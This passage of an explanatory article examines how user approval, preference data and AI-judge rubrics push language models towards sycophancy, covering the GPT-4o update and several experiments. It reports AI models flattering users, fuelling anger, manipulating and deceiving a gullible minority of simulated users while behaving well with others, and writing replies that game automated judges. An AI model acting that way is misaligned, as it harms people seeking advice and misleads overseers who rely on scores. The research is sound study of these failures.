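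To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as a good sign and relabelled some neutral messages as positive when the same user had been positive about a similar topic within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples, enlarging the positive set by 29 per cent. The researchers checked 20 cases and judged that 90 per cent supported the idea. The idea is less reliable for advice. The woman might ask another question because the answer helped, because it confused her, or because it made her angrier with her sister and she wanted to carry on.

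Complaints can mislead too, since users often object when a model rightly refuses a request. Someone who asks how to read a sister's private messages may well call the refusal useless. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such unjustified complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of the final 186,000. When they retrained their smaller reward model without those corrections, its accuracy in recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy in preferring helpful answers when the question was harmless rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent. The uncorrected model seems to have learnt to prefer an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. The correction worked, but it relied on an AI model to determine which users' complaints should count.

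A few heavy users can also dominate the data. On datasets of the same size, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people did consistently better. But even a very broad group includes only people who chose to write again after reading the advice. Someone who read it, felt worse and closed the app looks the same in the data as someone who got what they needed.

### The GPT-4o update

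The best-known failure involving this signal happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published two posts explaining what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

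The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes such as fresher data and greater use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably added to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

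OpenAI didn't publish the weights for the reward signals, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The model learns to be frank at the lower weight and to flatter at the higher one, although neither reward model has changed.

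Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in its A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the results were good and users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because if people like being flattered, a test of whether they like the new model will favour the flattering one, for the same reason that the clicks did.

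OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. OpenAI still saw some value in thumbs ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

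The clicks can't have been the original source of GPT-4o's flattery. *ELEPHANT* tested the version released in November 2024, months before the update, and found that it already validated advice seekers 56 percentage points more often than human advisers did.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users learnt to manipulate and deceive them. When only a small minority of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learnt to manipulate that minority and behave properly with everyone else. Because the researchers built these gullible users into the simulation, the result shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people.

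About six months later, the GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour towards users in general, and people noticed within days. Manipulation of a small minority would be much harder to find, because average ratings and most spot checks would look normal.

### What people like after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how affirmation affects people's judgement and their opinion of the adviser. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, in which the community had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to endorse the user's actions about as often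 as commercial models do, or not to endorse them.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average difference between the affirming and disapproving conditions, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
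|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, but it was still clear after a single conversation. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones.

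Neither the reply's tone nor the label saying who wrote it made a detectable difference to these judgements. A warm, affirming reply was no more persuasive than a machine-like one. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

Yet people preferred the affirming replies, rating their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher and placing more trust in the source's competence and integrity. In the live chats, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return with similar questions. Some called the affirming model "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the woman could think she had received a balanced opinion when the reply had barely mentioned her sister.

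A developer who collected these ratings would get a usable reward signal, and it would favour affirmation. In the live chats, the affirming group's quality ratings were 0.46 points higher on average, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the affirming group would rate their chat higher than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time. Many people would still have rated the disapproving chat higher.

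The experiments' design limits what we can conclude about harm. They had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as implicit agreement, so we can't tell how much the affirming replies raised people's belief that they were right and how much the disapproving ones lowered it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person.

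That limitation matters less for choosing reward signals. People rated the reply that took their side higher, even in imagined conflicts where many outsiders had blamed the character they were playing. So the ratings can't have depended much on whether the character deserved the support.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users reward accuracy as well as agreement. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The baseline had no extra instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and two sycophantic versions had milder or stronger instructions to support the user.

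The researchers first tested the versions on benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of ordinary knowledge questions. On TruthfulQA, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The last column gives the share of replies to personal and social questions that validated the user.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA after pressure | Validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% |
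| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed enormously in whether they stuck to it. This difference appears only when the user pushes back, so a single approval score from a calm conversation would miss it.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

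People therefore rated the version that challenged them lower than the normal model, but did not rate the more flattering version detectably higher. This is consistent with the experiments on quarrels, which compared only affirmation and disapproval. If the pattern holds more widely, training on such ratings would discourage a model from becoming more independent than it already is, but might not make it much more flattering. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a modest preference for flattery.

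The "gap" in the title compares results from two different kinds of task. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, where there was no correct answer, so nobody in the study saw a right and a wrong answer and chose the wrong one. The prompts also changed both tone and agreement, and the researchers can't say which lowered the ratings. If it was tone, a developer could make the objective version more tactful and perhaps keep its accuracy, but this may not work if people dislike even polite contradiction.

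In the study, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37 per cent of discussions, and talked for about the same number of turns. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline, although the overall test for this difference fell just short of significance after correction. Someone seeking advice might benefit from becoming less certain, but may not approve of the advice that caused it.

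In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A low rating for an independent adviser therefore doesn't prove that users rejected better help. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal much.

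### Whether preference data rewards flattery

All these experiments used replies designed to agree or disagree. Replies in ordinary preference data differ in many ways at once, and agreement may matter much less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH), crowdworkers pretended that the requests were their own. Chatbot Arena has votes from real users. In Community Alignment, which was designed for studying diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

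An AI judge scored how strongly each reply agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then counted how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, and how often it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Share choosing the more agreeable reply, without ties |
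|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

A reply can agree with the user without flattering them. If the woman says her sister still owes her £200, and the messages she pastes in confirm it, a good reply should accept that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also labelled whether each claim was valid. Preferred replies to valid factual claims were more agreeable by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Much of the overall gap comes from cases like these, where agreeing was appropriate. The researchers conclude that the data weakens the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

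That conclusion holds for the datasets as a whole, but less well for the moral and interpersonal claims, which are closest to personal advice. The next table gives the gaps for those claims.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, so voters favoured agreement most where a good adviser would resist. Community Alignment leans slightly the other way, but its groups may be small, since the table includes any group with more than 100 comparisons. At that minimum size, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the 23.4 would be distinguishable from zero but the 3.4 and −2.3 would not.

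The importance of the user's claim didn't have a consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project asked for judgements may explain part of the contrast. Arena voters pick a personal favourite, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. The people, questions and replies also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. It does suggest that "what users prefer" depends partly on how a developer asks them.

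*ELEPHANT* reports quite similar figures but seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. In 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, 38 per cent of preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33 per cent of rejected ones. Preferred replies were also more often indirect, meaning that they avoided clear guidance (58 per cent against 54). In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5 and 4 per cent for validation, and 47 and 41 per cent for indirectness. All these differences were statistically significant. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the situation.

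The two studies mainly disagree about what to call a small gap. ELEPHANT's measure of validation doesn't separate deserved support from undeserved support, so appropriate kindness may account for part of its gap. One of its three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from an AI model rather than from users.

A small gap is not necessarily harmless, because training can magnify it. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the standard objective is best satisfied by multiplying the odds of one answer against another by

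$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

A 59 per cent preference for the more agreeable reply corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.36. Suppose a model starts out giving an agreeable and a frank answer equally often, and nothing else affects the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, full optimisation would make it give the agreeable answer 97 per cent of the time. With Community Alignment's much weaker preference, the figure would be about 73 per cent. Real replies differ in accuracy and much else, and training normally stops well before this limit, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

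Pairs where agreement was right also carry a risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn from many valid claims that agreement in general earns a reward, and then agree with invalid claims too. This could happen even if every label were correct.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) poses a more basic challenge to the view that preference training causes sycophancy. The paper tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families with published versions from each stage of training, on three sycophancy benchmarks. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the social benchmark, which includes requests for advice, Tülu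 3's score rose from 47.5 to 74.5 per cent with imitation training, then fell to 73.7 after preference training.

One of the largest later increases came during OLMo 3's final training stage, which used verifiable rewards rather than approval. The model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. A developer who removed every preference label from these recipes would still have a very sycophantic model.

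These results don't fully rule out harm from rewarding users' approval. None of the three recipes used live thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings like those OpenAI had added, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The example answers may also pass on older preferences, because developers often generate such answers with existing chat models. If those models learnt to please people from preference data, a new model can learn to do the same by imitating them.

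Preference training can also reduce flattery if the preferred replies are chosen to discourage it. In *ELEPHANT*, the researchers built pairs of replies to users' requests. They marked the less validating reply as preferred when human advisers had not validated the user, and the more validating reply when the advisers had. Training a Llama model on these pairs with DPO brought its validation rate on general requests from 59 percentage points above the human level to 12 below it. The method failed to stop the model from accepting users' questionable framing of a situation.

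The claim that approval teaches flattery is therefore true only in a narrower form. People rate replies that take their side somewhat higher, and training on those ratings can strengthen a tendency to flatter that the model usually already has. The effect depends heavily on who gives the approval and how the developer asks for it. It may be strongest in quarrels like the one between the sisters, where Arena voters favoured agreement even with claims that deserved a challenge. If the woman clicks to approve a reply, that is still good evidence that the reply addressed her question, but very weak evidence that she was right about her sister.

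## Judgements by another AI model as a reward signal

Developers can tell an AI judge what to look for, but they can't control why a user clicks thumbs-up. Suppose a man learns from photographs that an old friend married without inviting him. He tells a model that she clearly never cared about him and asks for help writing a message to end the friendship. During training, the model writes several replies. A second model, the judge, receives his message, one or more of the replies, and a set of principles or a rubric. It scores a reply or chooses between replies, and that score or choice becomes the reward.

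Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this method in an experiment on judges' instructions. The model in training wrote eight replies to each question. Their judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read one reply at a time and gave it a whole-number score $s$ from 1 to 5, along with its reasons. The reward was

$$r = \frac{s-1}{4}$$

GRPO then compared each reply's reward with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eight rewards:

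$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If all eight replies score 4, every $A_i$, which sets how strongly training favours reply $i$, is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If one reply scores 5, its $A_i$ is about 2.6 whether the other seven all score 4 or all score 1. Training can therefore favour a reply that the judge slightly prefers for a warmer phrase as strongly as one that the judge finds to be the only safe reply of the eight.

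### From principles to rubrics

Researchers at Anthropic introduced this kind of training in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. A model compared pairs of answers using written principles, and a reward model learnt from its choices. Later work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback applied the idea more widely, and some developers used the judging model's score directly instead of training a separate reward model. By 2025, researchers were also giving judges rubrics for individual questions, including rubrics that physicians wrote for health advice.

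Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes using a judge to reduce sycophancy in the company's own model, Claude. In about 38,000 conversations from a large sample, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback, compared with 9 per cent of the rest.

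Anthropic chose to work on relationships, where sycophantic conversations were most numerous. It invented scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

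Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though they had written the earlier replies themselves. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the drop, because much else had changed between the two models. The choice of conversations may also have favoured Opus 4.7. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, its rate would be higher partly because it was tested on cases it was already known to have handled badly.

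Claude models also did the grading in the study, although staff checked a small number of results by hand. If Claude tends to be unfair to a partner who isn't there to give their side, it could miss this both as the judge in training and as the grader in the test.

### The case for a judge

The strongest argument for AI judges is that they can score many more replies than people can. Each training run by Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed 128 scores a step for 1,000 steps, or 128,000 scores. Their main experiment had 41 runs, so it needed about 5.2 million. By comparison, OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians took two years to review 600,000 responses.

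An AI judge can also apply the same criteria to the last reply as to the first. Human raters get tired, and the three psychiatrists described earlier used the same scale differently even after practising together.

Developers can read and change the criteria an AI judge uses. If a rubric favours flattery, they can often find the responsible line, rewrite it and train again. If the reward model was trained on users' clicks instead, they have to infer that preference from its scores. A judge can also help with privacy. Anthropic used automated graders partly so that staff wouldn't have to read people's private conversations.

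### How judges go wrong

When a judge compares two replies, their order can influence its choice. Suppose it picks the better reply 90 per cent of the time when that reply comes first, but only 60 per cent of the time when it comes second. Random ordering makes it right 75 per cent of the time and prevents the bias from always helping the same model. The developer could also run the judge twice on each pair, with the order reversed, and keep only the pairs where it picks the same reply both times. If errors in the two verdicts are independent, this keeps 58 per cent of the pairs, and the judge is right on 93 per cent of those, but it takes twice as many judgements. Scoring each reply separately avoids the order effect.

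Length can affect either method. If a rubric's criteria can only add points, an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it, which encourages the model to mention everything. The rubric's wording can also affect length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a criterion for "analytical thoroughness" that rewards replies that leave few important angles unexplored, while the opposite criterion rewards getting to the point. A judge could apply either one perfectly and still teach the model to write longer or shorter replies. One way to check for this is to compare replies of similar length. For this reason, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) kept replies to between 90 and 140 words in one comparison in *FIGS*, a test of sycophancy in ten-turn conversations.

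A judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk in another experiment, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own replies and those of 13 other models. The judge in *FIGS*, a model from the GLM family, failed the related GLM 5.3 on 55.1 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. That failure rate doesn't show obvious favouritism, but a neutral judge might have failed GLM 5.3 more often.

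AI judges can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test in which a user challenges a model's answers to 400 questions about mathematics and medicine. They had GPT-4o grade the answers, then gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the same answers and instructions. GPT-4o flagged 93 questions as cases of sycophancy and Gemini flagged 40, with only 29 in common. The researchers examined 20 of Gemini's flags that their own judge had rejected. In 11, the model had kept a correct answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because its phrasing or format differed from the reference. In the other nine, the model had corrected a mistake.

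Those questions had correct answers, so the difference between the graders probably comes mostly from their ability. On more personal questions, judges may also have learned different standards in training, as GPT-4 seemed to have done when it favoured different qualities from forum voters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and asked them to find inappropriate agreement in 28,402 replies from preference datasets. Gemini 3 Flash Preview flagged 42.1 per cent of the replies, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6 per cent. Agreement between each pair of models, measured by kappa, was between 0.39 and 0.52. If a developer replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, measured sycophancy in the same replies would fall by more than a quarter.

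Finally, a model can learn to write for the judge instead of the person asking. The scorers from *ELEPHANT* count signs of sycophancy such as emotional validation and hedging. To show what replies written for these scorers might look like, Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to give orders, show no sympathy and challenge the user's assumptions. One user wrote that they lost their temper when people didn't grasp simple ideas, and asked how to be more patient. The reply began, "Stop treating your comprehension speed as the standard for everyone else."

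The validation scorer flagged only 2.5 per cent of the 200 replies, and the hedging scorer flagged none. The researchers' own judge rated 6.5 per cent of them as sycophantic, but 56.5 per cent as failing to respond properly to what the person had shared. The model was following a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce such replies. But bad replies got nearly perfect scores, and training reinforces high-scoring replies whether or not they are good.

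### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues set their judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so it should give the same reply nearly the same score each time. If its rubric rewards a reply for agreeing that the man's friend never cared about him, the judge will reward such a reply every time. Human raters with the same bad instructions would sometimes misread or ignore them, so the judge's consistency could make the training worse.

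Agreement with people is better evidence, but its strength depends on which people were asked and what they were asked. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings on two four-point scales, one for sycophancy and one for how well a reply responds to the person. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Comparison | Sycophancy | Response to the person |
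|---|---|---|
| Human raters with each other | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Judge with human labels, validation set | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Judge with human labels, separate test set | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the separate test set, the judge agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, so it can probably stand in for another rater using the same written rules. If the rules leave out something that matters to the person asking, the judge and the human raters can agree closely and both miss it.

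### Training on twenty values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for an apparently good quality could make a model more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. More than half scored 4 out of 5, including "helpfulness", which appears in 23.4 per cent of the conversations.

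The researchers narrowed the list to 200 values and gave Claude 20 pairs of replies, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate reply in random order. For each value, Claude predicted which replies a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer. On average, it predicted that the judge would prefer the sycophantic reply 80 per cent of the time. The instructions probably inflated this figure, because they told Claude how the value was supposed to cause sycophancy before asking for its predictions. The researchers then chose 20 of the highest-scoring values that were reasonably different from one another, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

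Each value had two rubrics, one that stressed the value and one that suppressed it by stressing its opposite. The request for rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them openly reward it. The rubric for social harmony rewards replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", while the opposing rubric rewards willingness to disagree and correct.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics, and one more copy with a neutral judge. All the copies used the same settings and the same pool of questions from real preference datasets. After 1,000 steps, each copy answered 3,328 test messages designed to get it to agree with something it shouldn't. A different AI grader, which wasn't given the training rubrics, judged whether each answer agreed inappropriately.

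| Training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Rubrics that stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Rubrics that suppressed the value | 36.93% |

The gap between the two kinds of rubric was 2.95 percentage points, or about 98 of the 3,328 messages. This is small, but for all 20 values, the copy trained to stress the value agreed inappropriately more often than its partner. If the rubrics made no difference, that result would be about as likely as a coin landing heads 20 times in a row. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

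The gaps were largest for these five values:

| Value | What the rubric stressing it rewards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views and not expressing doubt | 5.98 points |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account without question | 4.66 points |
| Social harmony | Finding common ground and avoiding corrections | 3.97 points |
| Responsiveness | Doing what the user asked, without caveats | 3.73 points |
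| User compliance | Agreeing with the user and never pushing back | 3.73 points |

The order of the rubrics in this table isn't reliable, because each rubric had one training run and the sampling error on each copy's rate is about 1.7 points either way. That may be why user compliance, the most openly sycophantic of the five rubrics, has a smaller gap than supportiveness.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and the gaps went in both directions. Stressing "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing "clinical precision" or "realistic expectations" reduced it. The effect depends on whether the written criteria reward agreement, even if the value's name sounds harmless. For "data responsibility", for example, the rubric that stresses the value rewards corrections of factual errors, while its opposite rewards going along with what the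 user believes.

The paired runs differed only in their rubrics, so they are good evidence that a rubric can make a model more or less sycophantic. They don't show how often that happens in commercial training, because the researchers deliberately chose values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. The researchers also used only one small model and one training method. A larger model might be less affected by the rubric, or it might follow the judge's preferences more closely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model might weaken the effect, and a rubric with several balanced criteria might do much less harm than one that stresses a single value.

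The test may also make the suppressed rubrics look safer than they are, because none of its messages contained a valid claim. A model that disagreed with every message would have got a perfect score. Some of the suppressed copies may have learnt to recognise bad claims, while others may simply have become more argumentative. Telling these apart would require testing the same copies on valid claims.

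### Deciding when agreement is wrong

The grader that produced these figures is designed to avoid treating all agreement as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used it in the study of preference data described in the previous section. The grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or religion, or unverifiable. It also considers how open the user seems to correction and what harm a mistake could do. It then classifies the model's response on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the two labels, so explicit validation counts as inappropriate agreement if the claim is invalid but is fine if the claim is valid.

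To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed about. The grader matched their final majority verdict on 275 replies, or 92 per cent. It flagged all 131 replies the majority considered inappropriate, so its 24 mistakes were all false alarms. It matched the majority on 93 per cent of the replies where the three researchers were unanimous, but on only 22 of the 28 (79 per cent) where they were still split after discussion. In a second test, it matched the joint verdict of five experts on 92 of 99 replies.

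A grader that leans towards false alarms will overstate how common sycophancy is. This bias affects the rubric experiment less, because the same grader scored both copies in every pair, so much of the error should cancel out. Some error would remain if one kind of rubric produced more of the borderline replies that the grader tends to flag.

A larger concern is the source of the validity labels. The grader produced those in the preference data, and Claude 4.5 Opus produced those for the test messages, labelling each claim as it wrote the message. In one message, a school student is building a university application essay around a statistic that schools with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The claim is labelled "invalid", although the accompanying explanation is only that the statistic is unsupported, which is a separate label under the grader's definitions. The student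 should hear that they need a source, but nobody has shown that the claim is false.

A person could look up that statistic, but there may be nothing to check a moral or personal claim against. The grader partly handles this with separate labels for contested, value-based and unverifiable claims. It then divides unverifiable claims into those that seem grounded in something real and those with signs of distorted thinking, such as a belief that large groups are conspiring against the user. The man's claim that his friend never cared about him could reasonably be labelled either unsupported or unverifiable but grounded. With the first label, the model would probably have to challenge him, whereas with the second, a sympathetic reply could be acceptable.

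Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that this kind of scoring doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. But 660 of the 3,298 unique test messages concern morality, and another 656 concern the users' beliefs about themselves. The label for many of these is another model's opinion, so the results are less secure for them than for factual messages.

The grader can still be useful on moral questions if it breaks them into parts. In one of the researchers' examples, a landlord ignored mould for six months and a tenant's daughter became ill. The tenant wants to create several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A good reply can accept that the anger makes sense and still object to fake reviews, because they would mislead other people and could get the tenant into legal trouble. The grader can mark the plan as bad without assessing how angry the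 tenant should be.

### Separating warmth from agreement

The tenant needs a reply that is sympathetic about the daughter's illness and firm about the fake reviews. A single sycophancy score can easily conflate those two qualities, so Pulipaka and colleagues score them separately. One scale measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence. The other, which they call calibrated validation, measures whether the model responds accurately and respectfully to what the person has shared.

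The sycophancy scale has seven rules. They allow a model to change its answer when the user provides new evidence, but not when the user merely insists, gets upset or mentions their seniority. Praise, blame and recommended actions must also match the evidence. The other scale has three rules, which require the model to acknowledge relevant feelings, describe them accurately and let the user make their own decisions.

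On each scale, the judge checks how the reply would change if part of it were removed. For sycophancy, that part is the strongest sentence that favours the user without justification. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same without that sentence, and more serious if the main message would change. For validation, the judge disregards the warm words and checks whether the reply is still clearly addressed to this person. "I'm sorry you're going through this" followed by generic advice could fail that test, while a reply without the word "sorry" could pass if it takes account of what the man said about his friendship.

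To see whether scorers could tell the two qualities apart, Pulipaka and colleagues built 50 pairs of replies to requests from *ELEPHANT*. The replies in each pair had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion supported by the evidence and the other simply endorsed the user. In one case, parents wouldn't let grandparents who had refused flu vaccinations hold their baby, but were more lenient with relatives who had tried to get vaccinated. The first reply supported protecting the baby and suggested applying one rule to everyone. The second called the user "an incredible parent" and the grandparents selfish.

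*ELEPHANT*'s validation scorer flagged all the justified replies and 96 per cent of the flattering ones, because both kinds were warm. The *FIGS* judge also flagged 96 per cent of the flattering replies, but none of the justified ones. The flattery was deliberately obvious, and subtler flattery would be harder to catch. The test also required a standard for the right conclusion. Twenty of the 50 requests came from r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the community had blamed, so the test may partly depend on that community's judgement.

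The separate scales also showed a drawback of telling models to be accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with an ordinary prompt and with one that put factual accuracy first. They also gave four of the models a third prompt that asked for accuracy and appropriate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for two of those four.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Response to the person |
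|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | at most 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | at most 1.8% |

The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them respond worse to the person. Anyone who looked only at the sycophancy scores would choose that prompt. The third prompt also reduced sycophancy substantially and avoided most of this decline. The researchers wrote and adjusted it using the same rules that the judge applied, so it might do less well in an independent test.

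Scoring warmth and agreement separately would probably make a better reward than a single sycophancy score. However, Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on their judge, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the ten rules.

### Repairing a rubric line

The man with the uninvited friendship problem shows how one line can reward flattery. An invented rubric might say, "Reward replies that validate the user's view and avoid making him doubt it." This is close to the wording of the supportiveness rubric that produced the largest gap. Consider three possible replies:

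- **Reply A** says it is sorry he was left out, agrees that his friend never cared about him, and tells him to send the message.
- **Reply B** says that being left out by an old friend hurts, points out that he doesn't know why she did it, and suggests asking her before he ends the friendship.
- **Reply C** says only that he has no evidence about her motives and should ask her.

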